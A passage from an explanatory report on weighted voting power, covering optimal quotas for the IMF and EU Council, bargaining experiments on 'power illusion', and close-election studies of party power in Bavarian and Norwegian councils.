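Słomczyński and Życzkowski also solve a small model exactly, in which one voter has two votes and all the others have one. With nine voters, there are ten votes in total:

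| Quota | Coalitions to which the two-vote holder is pivotal | Coalitions to which each one-vote holder is pivotal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 126 | 56 | 2.25 |
| 7 | 84 | 42 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 36 | 22 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 9 | 7 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

At a quota of seven, power is exactly proportional to weight. The formula gives 6.7 votes, which in practice means seven.

*Penrose voting system and optimal quota* (2006) examined a system for the Council of the European Union in which each country's votes were proportional to the square root of its population. Penrose had proposed this rule to give citizens of different countries equal influence. With 27 members and a quota of 61.4 per cent, every country's power was within about 0.01 percentage points of its vote share. Germany, for example, had 9.55 per cent of the votes and 9.54 per cent of the power.

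The later paper compares the formula with the best quotas found numerically for the same voting system. For 15, 25 and 27 members, the best quotas were 64.4, 62.0 and 61.5 per cent, and the formula gives 64.9, 62.2 and 61.6. A simpler version needs only the number of voters:

best quota ≈ ½ × (1 + 1/√n)

For 27 members this gives 59.6 per cent. It is less accurate because it treats the voters as equal, but Słomczyński and Życzkowski suggest that it may suit companies, where holdings change often.

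A higher quota also makes proposals harder to pass. With a quota just over 50 per cent of the total weight, about half of all coalitions win. Raising the quota by one standard deviation of the coalitions' total weights makes power proportional to weight, but only about 16 per cent of coalitions then win. Each voter is also pivotal less often, with an absolute Banzhaf index about 39 per cent lower.

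The formula is reliable only when the largest vote share is small compared with √(sum of wᵢ²). With few voters, even the best quota may leave a large relative error. For example, the formula gives a quota of 85 per cent for the company with 50, 49 and 1 shares. At that quota, A and B each have half the power, which is close to their vote shares, but C is a dummy.

### The International Monetary Fund

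The IMF has 191 members. Its Board of Governors normally decides by a simple majority of votes, but some important decisions need 85 per cent. The Fund uses the word "quota" for a member's financial contribution, but in this report it still means the votes needed to pass a proposal.

Petróczy calculates every member's normalised Banzhaf index at quotas from 50 to 87 per cent. The table shows some of the results, in per cent:

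| Member | Power at a 50% quota | Vote share | Power at an 85% quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.26 | 16.49 | 2.90 |
| Japan | 5.54 | 6.14 | 2.90 |
| China | 5.49 | 6.08 | 2.90 |
| Germany | 4.84 | 5.31 | 2.90 |
| France and the UK, each | 3.70 | 4.03 | 2.89 |
| Italy | 2.78 | 3.02 | 2.81 |
| Brazil | 2.05 | 2.22 | 2.58 |
| Norway | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.22 |
| Iceland | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

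With a quota of 50 per cent, the United States' share of the power is much larger than its share of the votes, and the other large members' shares of the power are slightly smaller than their vote shares. With a quota of 58 per cent, the power index for the United States is 16.93 per cent, close to its vote share, and no member's power differs from its vote share by more than about 2.7 per cent of that share.

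The best quota is 59 per cent if one minimises the sum of the absolute differences between power and vote share, and 58 per cent if one minimises the sum of their squares or the largest ratio between power and vote share. Słomczyński and Życzkowski's formula gives 60.9 per cent. It is less accurate here than for the European Union because it assumes that every share is much smaller than √(sum of wᵢ²), and the United States' share is about three quarters of that.

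Petróczy's result is a good argument for considering the quota as well as the weights when reforming a voting system. It does not settle whether the IMF should adopt a quota of 58 per cent. That quota would match power more closely to vote share, but only 26 per cent of coalitions would win, so more proposals would be blocked.

### Why the index barely registers the American veto

With a quota of 85 per cent, the United States is the only member that can block a decision alone, because the other 190 members have only 83.51 per cent of the votes. If the American share fell to 15 per cent or less, the others could reach the quota without it and the veto would disappear. Japan has no veto, since the other members have 93.86 per cent. Yet the United States and Japan have the same normalised Banzhaf index, 2.90 per cent.

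The reason is that the index measures how many coalitions a member can decide, and a veto can depend on very few of them. Adding a voter to a winning coalition gives another winning coalition, so the number of coalitions to which voter i is pivotal equals:

(winning coalitions with i) − (winning coalitions without i)

No winning coalition leaves out the United States, and only a tiny share leave out Japan. A winning coalition needs 85 per cent of the votes, so it can leave out members with up to 15 per cent. If it leaves out Japan, it can leave out only another 8.86 per cent. There are far more ways to leave out dozens of small members than to leave out Japan and only a few others. Since the indices of the United States and Japan agree to two decimal places, Japan must be missing from fewer than one winning coalition in 500. Brazil is missing from about one in 18, so its index is lower.

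Losing the veto would barely lower the American absolute index. If the American share fell from just above 15 per cent to exactly 15 per cent, the other 190 members together would reach 85 per cent. This would affect only one of the 2¹⁹⁰ coalitions of the other members, so the index would fall by 1/2¹⁹⁰.

Raising the quota to 85 per cent also brings the large members' absolute indices close to zero if members vote by coin toss. The normalised index does not show this, because it only compares members with one another. With a 50 per cent quota, the bell curve implies that the United States is pivotal about three quarters of the time. With an 85 per cent quota and coin-toss voting, it is pivotal in well under one vote in a thousand, because proposals hardly ever get enough support for its vote to matter.

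A veto matters most when nearly all the other members vote yes, which almost never happens if each member is equally likely to vote yes or no. If each member instead votes yes with probability 95 per cent, independently of the others, the United States is pivotal in more than 99 per cent of decisions that need an 85 per cent majority. This is because the other members voting yes nearly always hold the 68.51 per cent of votes needed to pass a proposal with US support. Japan is pivotal in only about one decision in 20.

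The Shapley–Shubik index also separates the two countries, giving the United States about 18 per cent and Japan 7 per cent if we treat the remaining members as an ocean. Petróczy does not use this index, citing Leech's evidence that it understates the power of large shareholders. At an 85 per cent quota, however, it reflects the difference between a member with a veto and a large member without one much better than the Banzhaf index does.

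The vote shares in Petróczy's study were still current in spring 2026. She dates the next increase in members' contributions to the end of 2024, but Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026) reports that the increase still needed the US Congress's approval in April 2026. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026), from the following month, is about giving members more time to agree. The IMF's list of members' votes still refers to payments under an earlier review.

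Even when the increase takes effect, it should hardly change any member's power. It raises total contributions by 50 per cent, and if every member's contribution rises by the same proportion, vote shares stay almost the same. Each member also has basic votes that don't depend on its contribution, but the IMF fixes the sum of these at 5.502 per cent of all votes, so they grow in proportion too.

### Decisions on a scale

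All these thresholds exist because a proposal either passes or fails. Some decisions, such as setting a tax rate or a pension contribution, allow many outcomes. *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem, 2019) studies votes in which each voter names a number between 0 and 1 and a rule combines the numbers into a single result.

If the rule is a weighted average, the outcome is:

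w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is voter i's position and wᵢ is its vote share. If voter i moves its position by 0.1, the outcome moves by 0.1 times wᵢ, whatever positions the others take. Influence is therefore exactly proportional to weight, and every extra vote adds the same amount of influence.

Kurz and his co-authors confirm this with a version of the Shapley–Shubik index for such decisions. The voters announce their positions one at a time in random order, and each announcement narrows the range of possible outcomes. A voter's index is the average amount its announcement narrows that range. If the outcome is a weighted average of the positions, the width of the range equals the total weight of the voters who have not yet spoken, so voter i's announcement shrinks it by exactly wᵢ, regardless of the order.

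If every position is either 0 for no or 1 for yes, the weighted average of the positions is the share of votes in favour. That share is also the probability that the supporters reach a quota drawn at random between zero and the total. Each voter therefore has the same influence over the chance of passing a proposal under a random quota as over the outcome under a weighted average.

The weighted median is another common way to combine positions. If the voters' weights are added in order from the lowest position to the highest, the outcome is the position of the voter whose weight takes the total past one half.

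In Napel's council, the members have 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes. Suppose they want tax rates of 10, 20 and 40 per cent respectively.

| Votes of the members who want 10, 20 and 40% | Weighted average | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|
| 48, 37, 15 | 18.2% | 20% |
| 48, 27, 25 | 20.2% | 20% |
| 51, 34, 15 | 17.9% | 10% |

Moving ten points of votes from the second member to the third raises the average by two percentage points but leaves the median unchanged. Moving three points from the second member to the first lowers the average only slightly, but it gives the first member a majority, so the median drops from 20 per cent to 10.

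The weighted median has the same thresholds as simple majority voting. For example, it is at most 15 per cent exactly when the members who want a rate of 15 per cent or less have a majority. The same is true of every other rate, so a change in weights can affect the median only if it changes which coalitions win. If the voters' positions are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, every order along the scale is equally likely. If there are also no ties between coalitions, a voter's chance of being the weighted median equals its Shapley–Shubik index under simple majority. With the original weights, this is 1/3 for each of the three members.

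The smoothness of the weighted average gives voters a reason to exaggerate. If the member with 15 per cent of the votes asks for a tax rate of 100 per cent instead of 40, the average rises from 18.2 per cent to 27.2, while the median stays at 20 per cent.

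## Do people in experiments bargain by pivotal status or by number of votes?

A power index depends only on which coalitions win, but people who bargain over money can also see how many votes each of them has. Experimenters can separate the two influences by giving some participants more votes than others without changing which coalitions win. If the participants with more votes then earn more, people are responding to the number of votes. Some economists call this mistake of treating votes as power "power illusion". Many of the experiments use a bargaining model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989.

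### The Baron–Ferejohn model

A group has to divide a fixed sum of money under a voting rule. Bargaining takes place in rounds:

1. Chance selects one member, who proposes a division of the money.
2. The members vote on the proposal and cannot amend it.
3. If the supporters' votes reach the quota, everyone receives the proposed amount and the game ends.
4. Otherwise chance selects a proposer again, and a new round begins.

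In some versions, the money shrinks by a fixed proportion after each failed vote.

Suppose there are three members, any two can pass a proposal, all are equally likely to propose and the money does not shrink. Before a round starts, each member can expect a third of the money on average. That is also what they can expect if a proposal fails, because the next round is the same. Someone who cares only about money therefore accepts any offer of at least a third. The proposer needs one supporter, so they offer one member a third, keep two thirds and give the other member nothing. These shares fit the original expectation, since each member proposes a third of the time and is the proposer's partner another third of the time:

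(1/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 1/3

This solution assumes that nobody's strategy depends on earlier rounds. Without that assumption, the game has many other equilibria.

The number of votes plays no part in the calculation. If the members have 45, 45 and 9 votes and need a majority of the 99, any two can still win, so the offers are the same. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, prove that the members' expected shares stay equal even if some of them propose more often than others. Suppose that each member's chance of proposing is proportional to its votes. The member with 9 votes then proposes only one time in eleven. But if it expected less than a third, it would be the cheapest partner and the other two would always choose it, which would raise its expected share. When the two large members behave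 alike, the shares balance if they choose the small member nine times out of ten:

(1/11 × 2/3) + (10/11 × 9/10 × 1/3) = 1/3

The right to propose is valuable even to a dummy. Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009), in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, apply the model to the EEC's Council of 1958, with every country equally likely to propose. Germany, France and Italy can each expect 23.8 per cent of the money, and Luxembourg 4.8 per cent. Luxembourg is a dummy, so no other country would pay for its vote. But one time in six it proposes, and can buy the votes of the three large countries for 23.8 per cent each and keep the remaining 28.6 per cent. In this model, a member's votes affect its payoff only through the coalitions they can complete, but the payoff also depends on who may propose.

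### Three blocs with 45, 45 and 9 votes

Frechette and his co-authors tested the model with groups of three students at Ohio State University, who divided $30. Each student controlled a bloc of votes and had to cast them together. In one treatment, each bloc had 33 votes. In a second, the blocs had 45, 45 and 9 votes, and each student had the same chance of proposing. A third treatment used the same blocs but made each student's chance of proposing proportional to their votes.

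The rival prediction, Gamson's law, was that coalition partners receive shares in proportion to the votes they bring. If a 45-vote bloc formed a coalition with the 9-vote bloc, the larger bloc would get $25 and the smaller one $5. The small bloc would also be in every winning coalition that formed, because it would take the smallest share.

Neither happened in the second treatment. When they proposed, inexperienced students with 45 votes asked for 53 per cent of the money, and those with 9 votes asked for 48 per cent. Experienced students asked for 53 and 52 per cent respectively. The difference among inexperienced students does not show that large blocs exploited their size, because inexperienced students with equal votes asked for 55 per cent. An offer of $5 would have had almost no chance of being accepted, since students voted against at least 97 per cent of offers below a third of the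 money.

When large blocs proposed more often, the small bloc became a more popular partner, as the model predicts. Experienced students with 45 votes included the small bloc in 77 per cent of their proposals and the other large bloc in 47 per cent, with some proposals including both. This is much less lopsided than the predicted ratio of nine to one, but with only 15 experienced students in the treatment, the main statistical test could not rule out that ratio.

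The model was less accurate about the proposer's advantage. Proposers whose offers passed kept between 49 and 55 per cent on average, less than the two thirds it predicted. The experiment supports the model's prediction that extra votes are worthless when they complete no new coalitions, but not the exact division it predicted, and its samples were small. Frechette and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Daniel Diermeier and Rebecca Morton, which ended after five rounds, found shares that were proportional to votes or more equal than that.

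### Five players, five different numbers of votes

People can fairly easily see that any two of three blocs can win. *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining* (Maaser, Paetzel and Traub, 2019) made the problem harder by using groups of five. Each group divided 150 tokens, and any three players could pass a proposal. In one treatment this was obvious, because everyone had one vote and the quota was three. Other treatments used [7; 3, 3, 3, 2, 2] and [18; 9, 8, 7, 6, 5]. In the second of these games, the three smallest players together have 18 votes and the two largest have only 17, so all five are pivotal equally often.

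The participants played 20 games, with a new number of votes in each. At first, those with more votes did better. During the first ten games of the [18; 9, 8, 7, 6, 5] treatment, each extra vote was worth about 1.4 tokens to a proposer. Among players voting on someone else's proposal, it was worth about 1.6 tokens to women and 2.5 to men.

The advantage later reversed for these responders. In the last ten games, each extra vote reduced women's earnings by about 1.9 tokens and men's by about 2.5. Players with nine votes received an offer 85.5 per cent of the time in the first half but only 66.7 per cent in the second. This is probably because some still treated votes as power and remained harder to please. Even among experienced players, those with many votes were less likely to accept an offer of 30 tokens or more, although the model predicts that everyone should accept 30. Proposers seem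 to have learned to look for partners who would accept less.

Maaser and colleagues conclude that the early effects of unequal votes become small or disappear as participants gain experience. They also find that complexity slows this learning and that a break halfway through speeds it up. By contrast, the 2017 version of the study, *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining* (Maaser, Traub and Paetzel, 2017), reports "strong evidence" of power illusion and advises designers of voting systems to pay attention to it.

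The two conclusions are compatible if the earlier, stronger one applies to beginners. It may be more relevant just after a reform, when nobody has had time to learn what the new weights mean. The later conclusion is a better guide to a committee whose members have bargained under the same rule for years.

### Crossing a threshold in the laboratory

Holding pivotal status constant shows whether people respond to votes that do not matter. Whether they respond when a threshold is crossed is a separate question, and Drouvelis and colleagues come closest to testing it. They had 160 students at the University of Nottingham divide 120 points in three different games:

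- [5; 3, 2, 2], in which the player with three votes has a veto and needs either of the others;
- [4; 3, 2, 2], in which any two players can win;
- [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], in which the player with three votes can win with either player who has two, and the other three can win together.

The first game has the same winning coalitions as the company [51; 50, 49, 1]. Lowering the quota from five to four has the same effect as when A sold one more share to C and lost its veto. The third game keeps the original quota and adds a voter with one vote.

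Each student played ten games of the same kind. The table compares their average earnings in the last four games with what they would have earned if the points had been divided according to votes, the model's prediction or the Shapley–Shubik index.

| Game | Player | In proportion to votes | Baron–Ferejohn model | Shapley–Shubik index | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5; 3, 2, 2] | 3 votes | 51 | 118 | 80 | 79 |
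| | 2 votes | 34 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| [4; 3, 2, 2] | 3 votes | 51 | 40 | 40 | 41 |
| | 2 votes | 34 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] | 3 votes | 45 | 45 | 50 | 51 |
| | 2 votes | 30 | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| | 1 vote | 15 | 15 | 10 | 8 |

The first two games have the same votes, but the quota is one lower in the second. The largest player's earnings fell by almost half, from 79 points to 41. Without the veto, players with three votes did not earn significantly more than those with two, and the two groups accepted and rejected offers in the same way.

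Adding a voter to the first game also removes the veto. This raised the earnings of the players with two votes from 21 points to 31. They seldom formed a coalition with the new voter, but being able to do so was enough to improve their terms. In coalitions with one of them, the player with the most votes took about 77 points in the first game and 66 in the third.

The largest player also earned more in the third game than in the second, although it never needs the new voter. Over all ten games, it belonged to 85 per cent of the minimal winning coalitions in the third game, compared with 63 per cent in the second. In the third game, a player with two votes needs two partners instead of one to win without the largest player.

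The Baron–Ferejohn model correctly predicts the direction of both effects of adding a voter, but it greatly overestimates the value of a veto. With 20 rounds available, a veto holder could in theory hold out until the others accepted almost nothing. In practice, a veto was worth about two thirds of the points.

The Shapley–Shubik index is within 2.5 points of every player's average earnings, which is surprisingly close for an index that ignores the bargaining procedure. This is only limited support for the index. The normalised Banzhaf index gives the same figures except in the veto game, where it implies 72 and 24 points. Average earnings over all ten veto games were 70 and 25, which is closer to Banzhaf, so which index fits better depends on how much experience the players have. The procedure matters too, since the largest player earned more in both the first and third games in an earlier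 experiment with less formal bargaining.

Different students played each game, so nobody gained or lost a veto during the experiment. The results therefore show that groups on either side of a threshold behave differently, but not how quickly people notice when they cross one.

### When each vote belongs to a person

In the experiments described so far, votes were only numbers on a screen. But a party with more seats has more members to satisfy, so it has a reason to ask for more money even if it has no more power. Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022), in *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, built this into an experiment with 432 students in Valencia. They divided groups of five into parties with 1, 2 and 2 members, and groups of seven into parties with 1, 1, 2 and 3. Each member counted as one vote. One randomly chosen member of each party bargained for it, and the party's members split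 its winnings equally.

In the game with three parties, any two could win, so two partners bargaining by pivotal status would split the payoff equally. If they instead paid each person equally, a party of two would get twice as much as a party of one. In the game with four parties, the largest could win with any one of the others, and the other three could win together. Bargaining by pivotal status would then give the largest party two thirds and its partner one third, however many members the partner has.

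The parties bargained freely on computers instead of taking turns making proposals. For the first minute they could suggest divisions of the money but not accept any. The treatments differed in when parties could form a binding coalition without first agreeing on how to divide the money. Kamm and Siegenthaler estimated how strongly a successful proposer's share followed each of the two principles.

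| When parties could bind themselves to a coalition | Weight on number of votes | Weight on pivotal status |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Only once they could also agree on a division | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| From the start | 0.69 | 0.19 |

In the first two treatments, pivotal status had a larger weight than the number of votes, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the third, the number of votes clearly mattered more. Actual shares in that treatment were typically only 2.3 percentage points away from equal pay per person, compared with 8 or 9 in the other treatments.

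Once a coalition is binding, its members can no longer threaten to leave for another partner. In a coalition of two, each party can block an agreement, so they have equal power, and an equal payment per person becomes an obvious compromise.

Small parties that committed early earned about 7.6 percentage points more, on average over both games, than the expected value of waiting. In the game with three parties, a small party that waited could get half the money later instead of a third now, but it would risk being left out. With a two-thirds chance of getting half, waiting would also be worth a third.

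These results make it harder to treat proportional shares as a mistake. In the third treatment, parties formed binding coalitions in a third of the first games and in every game from the seventh on. With experience, the results therefore moved towards shares proportional to votes, the opposite of what happened in the experiment with groups of five. We can't tell from the study how much difference the real party members made, because every treatment had them. The weight of 0.38 could reflect fairness between people, power illusion or both.

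### Too strong to be a good partner

Extra votes can also reduce a player's earnings when everyone understands what those votes do. In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) studied 240 participants at Wuhan University in groups of four. One player had either seven or nine votes, and the other three had four each. In both cases, the strong player could form a majority with any one of the weak players, and the three weak players could form one together. The two extra votes therefore didn't change which coalitions could win, and the strong player's Shapley–Shubik index was 1/2 either way.

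When players had to agree on a coalition and a division of the prize at the same time, the two extra votes had no significant effect. The strong player was in 86 per cent of winning coalitions when holding seven votes and 95 per cent when holding nine.

In another treatment, the players first formed a coalition and then voted within it on how to divide the prize. A division needed more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. A strong player with seven votes in a coalition with one weak player has 7 of the 11 votes, or 64 per cent, and needs the partner's consent. With nine votes, it has 9 of 13, or 69 per cent, and can take the whole prize. The two extra votes make the strong player a dictator within the coalition, even though they do not cross a threshold in the first vote.

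| | Strong player has 7 votes | Strong player has 9 votes |
|---|---|---|
| How often the strong player was in the winning coalition | 93% | 49% |
| Strong player's average share of the prize | 47% | 32% |
| Weak player's share when allied with the strong player alone | 49% | 26% |
| Weak player's share in a coalition of three weak players | 33% | 33% |

The weak players had good reason to avoid a partner with nine votes, since they could expect 26 per cent of the prize from joining that partner and 33 per cent from joining each other. Earlier proofs that a voter cannot gain power by losing votes assumed that the other voters' behaviour would not change. Here the others changed whom they were willing to join, so the strong player would have earned more with two fewer votes.

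Letting players send messages before choosing a coalition did not help. Strong players with nine votes asked for 49 per cent on average in their messages, but took 70 per cent once the coalition had formed. They were in only 40 per cent of winning coalitions.

Ke and colleagues chose the two-thirds rule partly to make the strong player's extra votes matter, so the size of this effect is little guide to how often it occurs elsewhere. The experiment does show that people can look ahead to a second threshold and act on it. If they had equated votes with power, or ignored votes, the strong player's success should not have depended so heavily on when the prize was divided.

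### Learning, complexity and fairness

Power illusion most convincingly explains how beginners behave when it is hard to see which coalitions can win. It cannot explain every early departure from theory, because beginners often ignore votes altogether. In the Nottingham experiment, 35 per cent of groups divided the points equally among all members in the first game, compared with 4 per cent in the last. Over the same period, the proportion of minimal winning coalitions rose from 35 to 90 per cent. The students were learning that they could leave someone out, as well as that extra votes might be worthless.

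Players' concern for fairness persists longer, but it mainly affects how coalition partners split the money. In the Ohio experiment, students' votes depended almost entirely on their own share, not on whether someone else received nothing. Many rejected offers of less than a third of the money, even when rejection was expensive. In one treatment, half the money disappeared after each failed vote, so the model predicts that a partner will accept a sixth, leaving the proposer five sixths. Experienced proposers received only 59 per cent on average. Their partners accepted somewhat less than in the original game, but rarely much below a third.

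A general dislike of inequality does not explain this pattern well. Drouvelis and his co-authors point out that in a repeated game with equal players, this dislike should make the division more unequal, not less. Someone who hates ending up behind the others has more to fear from being left out in the next round, so they should accept a lower offer now. A rule of thumb about the lowest acceptable share, or a dislike of inequality among people who do not think ahead, fits better.

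Fairness also seems to limit how much players gain from bargaining power. In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, Lu and Stancsics (2024) let groups of three bargain freely. Players with more bargaining power earned more only when a smaller coalition could credibly leave someone out. Even then, payoffs were much less unequal than the nucleolus predicts.

Shares can rise with votes even when neither fairness nor power illusion affects the bargaining. Frechette and colleagues simulated 198 elections among players who followed the Baron–Ferejohn model exactly. In half the elections the players had equal votes, and in the other half they had 45, 45 and 9, with the chance of proposing proportional to votes. In the simulated data, a bloc's payment rose by 0.40 percentage points for each extra percentage point of the winning coalition's votes that it held. The same calculation gave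 0.37 for real students without experience and 0.28 for those with it. Large blocs in the simulation received more because they proposed more often, kept two thirds when they did, and usually gave the other third to the small bloc. The size of the offer never depended on the partner's votes.

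## Do real parties gain when a few seats make them pivotal?

In an experiment, the researcher decides how many votes each participant has, whereas voters in an election give more seats to parties whose policies they like. If a town elects more left-wing councillors and then raises its taxes, the extra seats may have given the left more power, but the other parties may also have been responding to residents who wanted higher taxes.

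In *Do Parties Matter?*, a study of councils in Bavaria, Freier and Odendahl (2012) say that one of the main challenges for this research is separating power from voters' preferences. In *The Power of Parties*, a study of Norway, Fiva, Folke and Sørensen (2013) point out another problem, that policy also affects votes. If low spending on child care drives voters to parties that promise more of it, those parties will be strongest where spending is lowest. This may be why an ordinary regression finds almost no relationship between how much the councillors' parties favour child care and how much the council spends on it, even though a comparison of close elections does find one.

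### How thirteen votes can move a seat

Suppose two parties compete for three seats under a proportional rule that gives a party its first seat once it has more than a sixth of the votes. A party with 16 per cent gets no seats and one with 17 per cent gets one seat. Two towns with these results have almost the same voters but different councils, so a difference in their policies is more likely to come from the seat. Researchers call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design. Folke, who developed a version for proportional elections, assumes that councils where a party falls just above or just below a seat threshold are otherwise alike.

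With more than two parties, each party's threshold depends on every party's votes, so a party can lose a seat without losing any votes. Folke therefore measures the smallest total change in votes, across all parties, that would give a party another seat or take one away. Fiva and his co-authors count a party as close to a threshold if this change is less than a quarter of a percentage point.

Borge and Marcinko (2019), in *Party Effects on Residential Property Tax*, give the example of Vefsn, a Norwegian municipality where 6,123 people voted for a council of 35 in 2011. The seat rule divides each party's votes by 1.4, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the 35 highest results win seats. The Centre Party's third seat had a result of 88.8, and Labour's sixteenth would have had 86.6. With 13 fewer votes, the Centre Party would have lost that seat to Labour.

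That seat affected the power of parties that neither won nor lost it. The table compares the actual council with what it would have been if Labour had won the seat. A majority is 18 seats, and each party can join 128 possible coalitions of the other seven parties.

| Party | Seats: actual, then if Labour wins the seat | Coalitions to which it is pivotal | Normalised Banzhaf index (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
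| Labour | 15, then 16 | 118, then 122 | 70.2, then 78.2 |
| Progress | 6 | 10, then 6 | 6.0, then 3.8 |
| Conservative | 4 | 10, then 6 | 6.0, then 3.8 |
| Red | 3 | 10, then 6 | 6.0, then 3.8 |
| Centre | 3, then 2 | 10, then 6 | 6.0, then 3.8 |
| Liberal | 2 | 6 | 3.6, then 3.8 |
| Socialist Left and Christian Democrats, each | 1 | 2 | 1.2, then 1.3 |

With a sixteenth seat, Labour could have reached 18 with only the Liberals, or with only the Socialist Left and the Christian Democrats. In each case, the remaining parties would have fallen from 18 seats to 17. The Progress, Conservative and Red parties would have lost two fifths of their pivotal positions, although they would have kept the same number of seats. The Liberals' normalised index would have risen only because the total for all parties fell.

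But the seat would not have changed which side had a majority. Labour, the Socialist Left and the Red Party together had 19 seats and would have had 20. If the left always votes together, the extra seat does not take it past any threshold. Researchers therefore have to decide which coalitions are realistic before they can determine when a party becomes pivotal.

### Taxes in Bavaria

In *Do parties matter?*, Freier and Odendahl (2015) use a simulation algorithm to find close elections in Bavarian municipalities, which serve as an instrument for each party's voting power. An instrument is something that changes power but has no other connection with policy. They first predict a party's power from the near-random outcomes of close elections, then test whether tax rates follow the predicted power. This should remove from the comparison any power that a party has simply because its policies are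 popular.

They find that power affects taxes, though not always in the expected direction. When the centre-left Social Democratic Party (SPD) gains power, all three taxes that the municipalities control fall. When the Greens gain power, both property taxes rise considerably. These results hold across a range of specifications, and a separate comparison of close mayoral elections supports the result for the SPD.

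The result for the SPD is surprising because people usually expect the left to favour higher taxes. It is good evidence that shifts in power can change policy, but weaker evidence that the SPD got what it wanted. The party's local councillors may have preferred lower taxes, or a stronger SPD may have changed the bargain the other parties reached.

In *Do Absolute Majorities Spend Less?* (2012), Freier and Odendahl also study the threshold at which one party wins more than half the seats and becomes a dictator, regardless of which coalitions are realistic. Using close elections again, they find that absolute majorities spend more and set a higher property tax rate, although researchers usually assume that spending rises with the number of parties in government. This is a clear effect of a threshold on policy, but it concerns the largest possible jump in power and is weak evidence about the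 smaller jumps that occur when no party has a majority.

### A majority, or just another seat?

In 2007, left-wing parties won 23 of the 45 council seats in Gjøvik, another Norwegian municipality. The right fell about one percentage point of the vote short of a majority. The right-wing Progress Party wanted better care for the elderly and no property tax. In *The Power of Parties*, the published version of their study, Fiva, Folke and Sørensen (2018) ask what would have happened if the party had won one more seat. The extra seat would have given the right a majority if it came from the left, but if it came from another right-wing party, the left would have kept its majority and the council's average position would have moved slightly to the right.

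The 2013 version estimates the two effects separately, using data on about 400 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. To estimate the effect of winning a majority, the researchers simulate changes in the vote to see how close each council was to a change in majority. They then compare councils where the left narrowly won a majority with councils where it narrowly fell short.

To measure the gradual effect, the study places every party on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), using a survey of councillors. The Socialist Left is at 2.0, Labour at 3.6 and the Progress Party at 8.4. A council's position is the average of its parties' positions, weighted by their seats. This is the weighted average from the discussion of decisions on a scale, in which every seat has the same influence. In a council of 45, replacing a Labour member with one from the Progress Party moves the average by 4.8/45, or about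 0.11 points. The study uses only the part of this average that depends on seats won or lost by a few votes.

The table gives the results in ordinary units, with approximate 95 per cent ranges in brackets. Both columns come from models that account for the election period and the local population.

| Policy | Left-wing bloc narrowly wins a majority | Council's average position moves one standard deviation to the left |
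|---|---|---|
| Chance of having a property tax, percentage points | +27 (11 to 43) | +13 (0 to 26) |
| User charges per resident, kroner | −200 (−530 to 140) | +280 (20 to 530) |
| Share of spending on child care, percentage points | −0.2 (−0.8 to 0.4) | +0.5 (0.1 to 1.0) |
| Share of spending on care for the elderly, percentage points | +0.2 (−1.8 to 2.2) | −1.6 (−3.1 to −0.1) |

The clearest jump is in the property tax. Just under two thirds of the observations in the study have one, and a narrow left-wing majority raises the chance of having one by about 27 percentage points. Narrowing the comparison from councils within 10 points of the majority threshold to those within 2.5 raises the estimate to 40 points, but it leaves only 118 observations and doubles the margin of error to about 34 points.

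The other three policies show no clear jump at the majority threshold, but they change with the council's average position. Councils further to the left spend a larger share of their money on child care and a smaller share on the elderly, which matches what their councillors said they wanted. They also charge more for water, sewage and rubbish collection. Fiva and colleagues explain that councils have to fund low charges with money that could go to welfare services.

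The first column shows the effect of crossing one threshold, which can take a single seat. The second shows the difference between councils one standard deviation apart, and one seat presumably moves the average by only a fraction of that. For the property tax, a seat that changes the majority therefore matters much more than an ordinary one.

The contrast for spending is less certain than it looks, because the range for the effect of a majority on elderly care includes a reduction as large as the gradual estimate. Adding detailed controls for the parties' vote shares strengthens the gradual effect on child care but makes the estimate for the property tax too imprecise to be useful. In the first version, the researchers conclude that changes in majorities do not drive the effect on welfare services. In the 2018 version, Fiva and colleagues estimate both effects together and are more cautious.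 They attribute the effects on taxes and spending partly to majorities and partly to shifts in the council's average position that leave the majority unchanged, and they describe the spending estimates as "rather imprecise". Borge and Marcinko report that in this joint analysis, both a left-wing majority and a larger left-wing seat share make a tax on homes more likely.

Luck does appear to decide the close seats. Left-wing and right-wing councils normally differ in the make-up of their populations, but these differences disappear when Fiva and colleagues look only at the part of a council's position that close seats explain. Norway also changed its rule for allocating seats in 2003, so the researchers could recalculate who would have narrowly won or lost under whichever rule was not in force. These imaginary wins should not affect policy, and only two of the thirty effects tested were significant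 at the 10 per cent level, when three would be expected by chance.

### What a gradual effect can hide

The Norwegian results are strong evidence against the idea that only the majority bloc has influence. When the Socialist Left gains seats from Labour, spending on child care rises significantly, even though both parties belong to the left and the majority does not change. The results are also hard to explain if the median party decides everything. The median party on a left–right scale is pivotal because both sides need it for a majority. The Progress Party and the Socialist Left have the most distinctive views on spending for the old and the young, but they are never the median party in the Norwegian councils.

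But a gradual effect could come from sudden jumps in individual councils rather than from every seat mattering a little. A seat that moves from Labour to the Socialist Left can still change which smaller coalitions have a majority, as the seat in Vefsn did. These thresholds occur in different places in different councils, so averaging over hundreds of councils would turn many separate jumps into a smooth slope, just as averaging over unknown weights does in theory. The estimates show that seats can matter without changing the majority bloc, but not whether the seats that mattered were pivotal in some other way.

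Results from Sweden are similarly mixed. Borge and Marcinko report that Per Pettersson-Lidbom compared narrow left-wing and right-wing majorities and found higher taxes and spending under the left. In a study of individual seats, part of the thesis *Parties, Power and Patronage*, Folke found large effects on immigration and environmental policy but no evidence of an effect on taxes. The parties that campaigned most on an issue had the largest effect on it.

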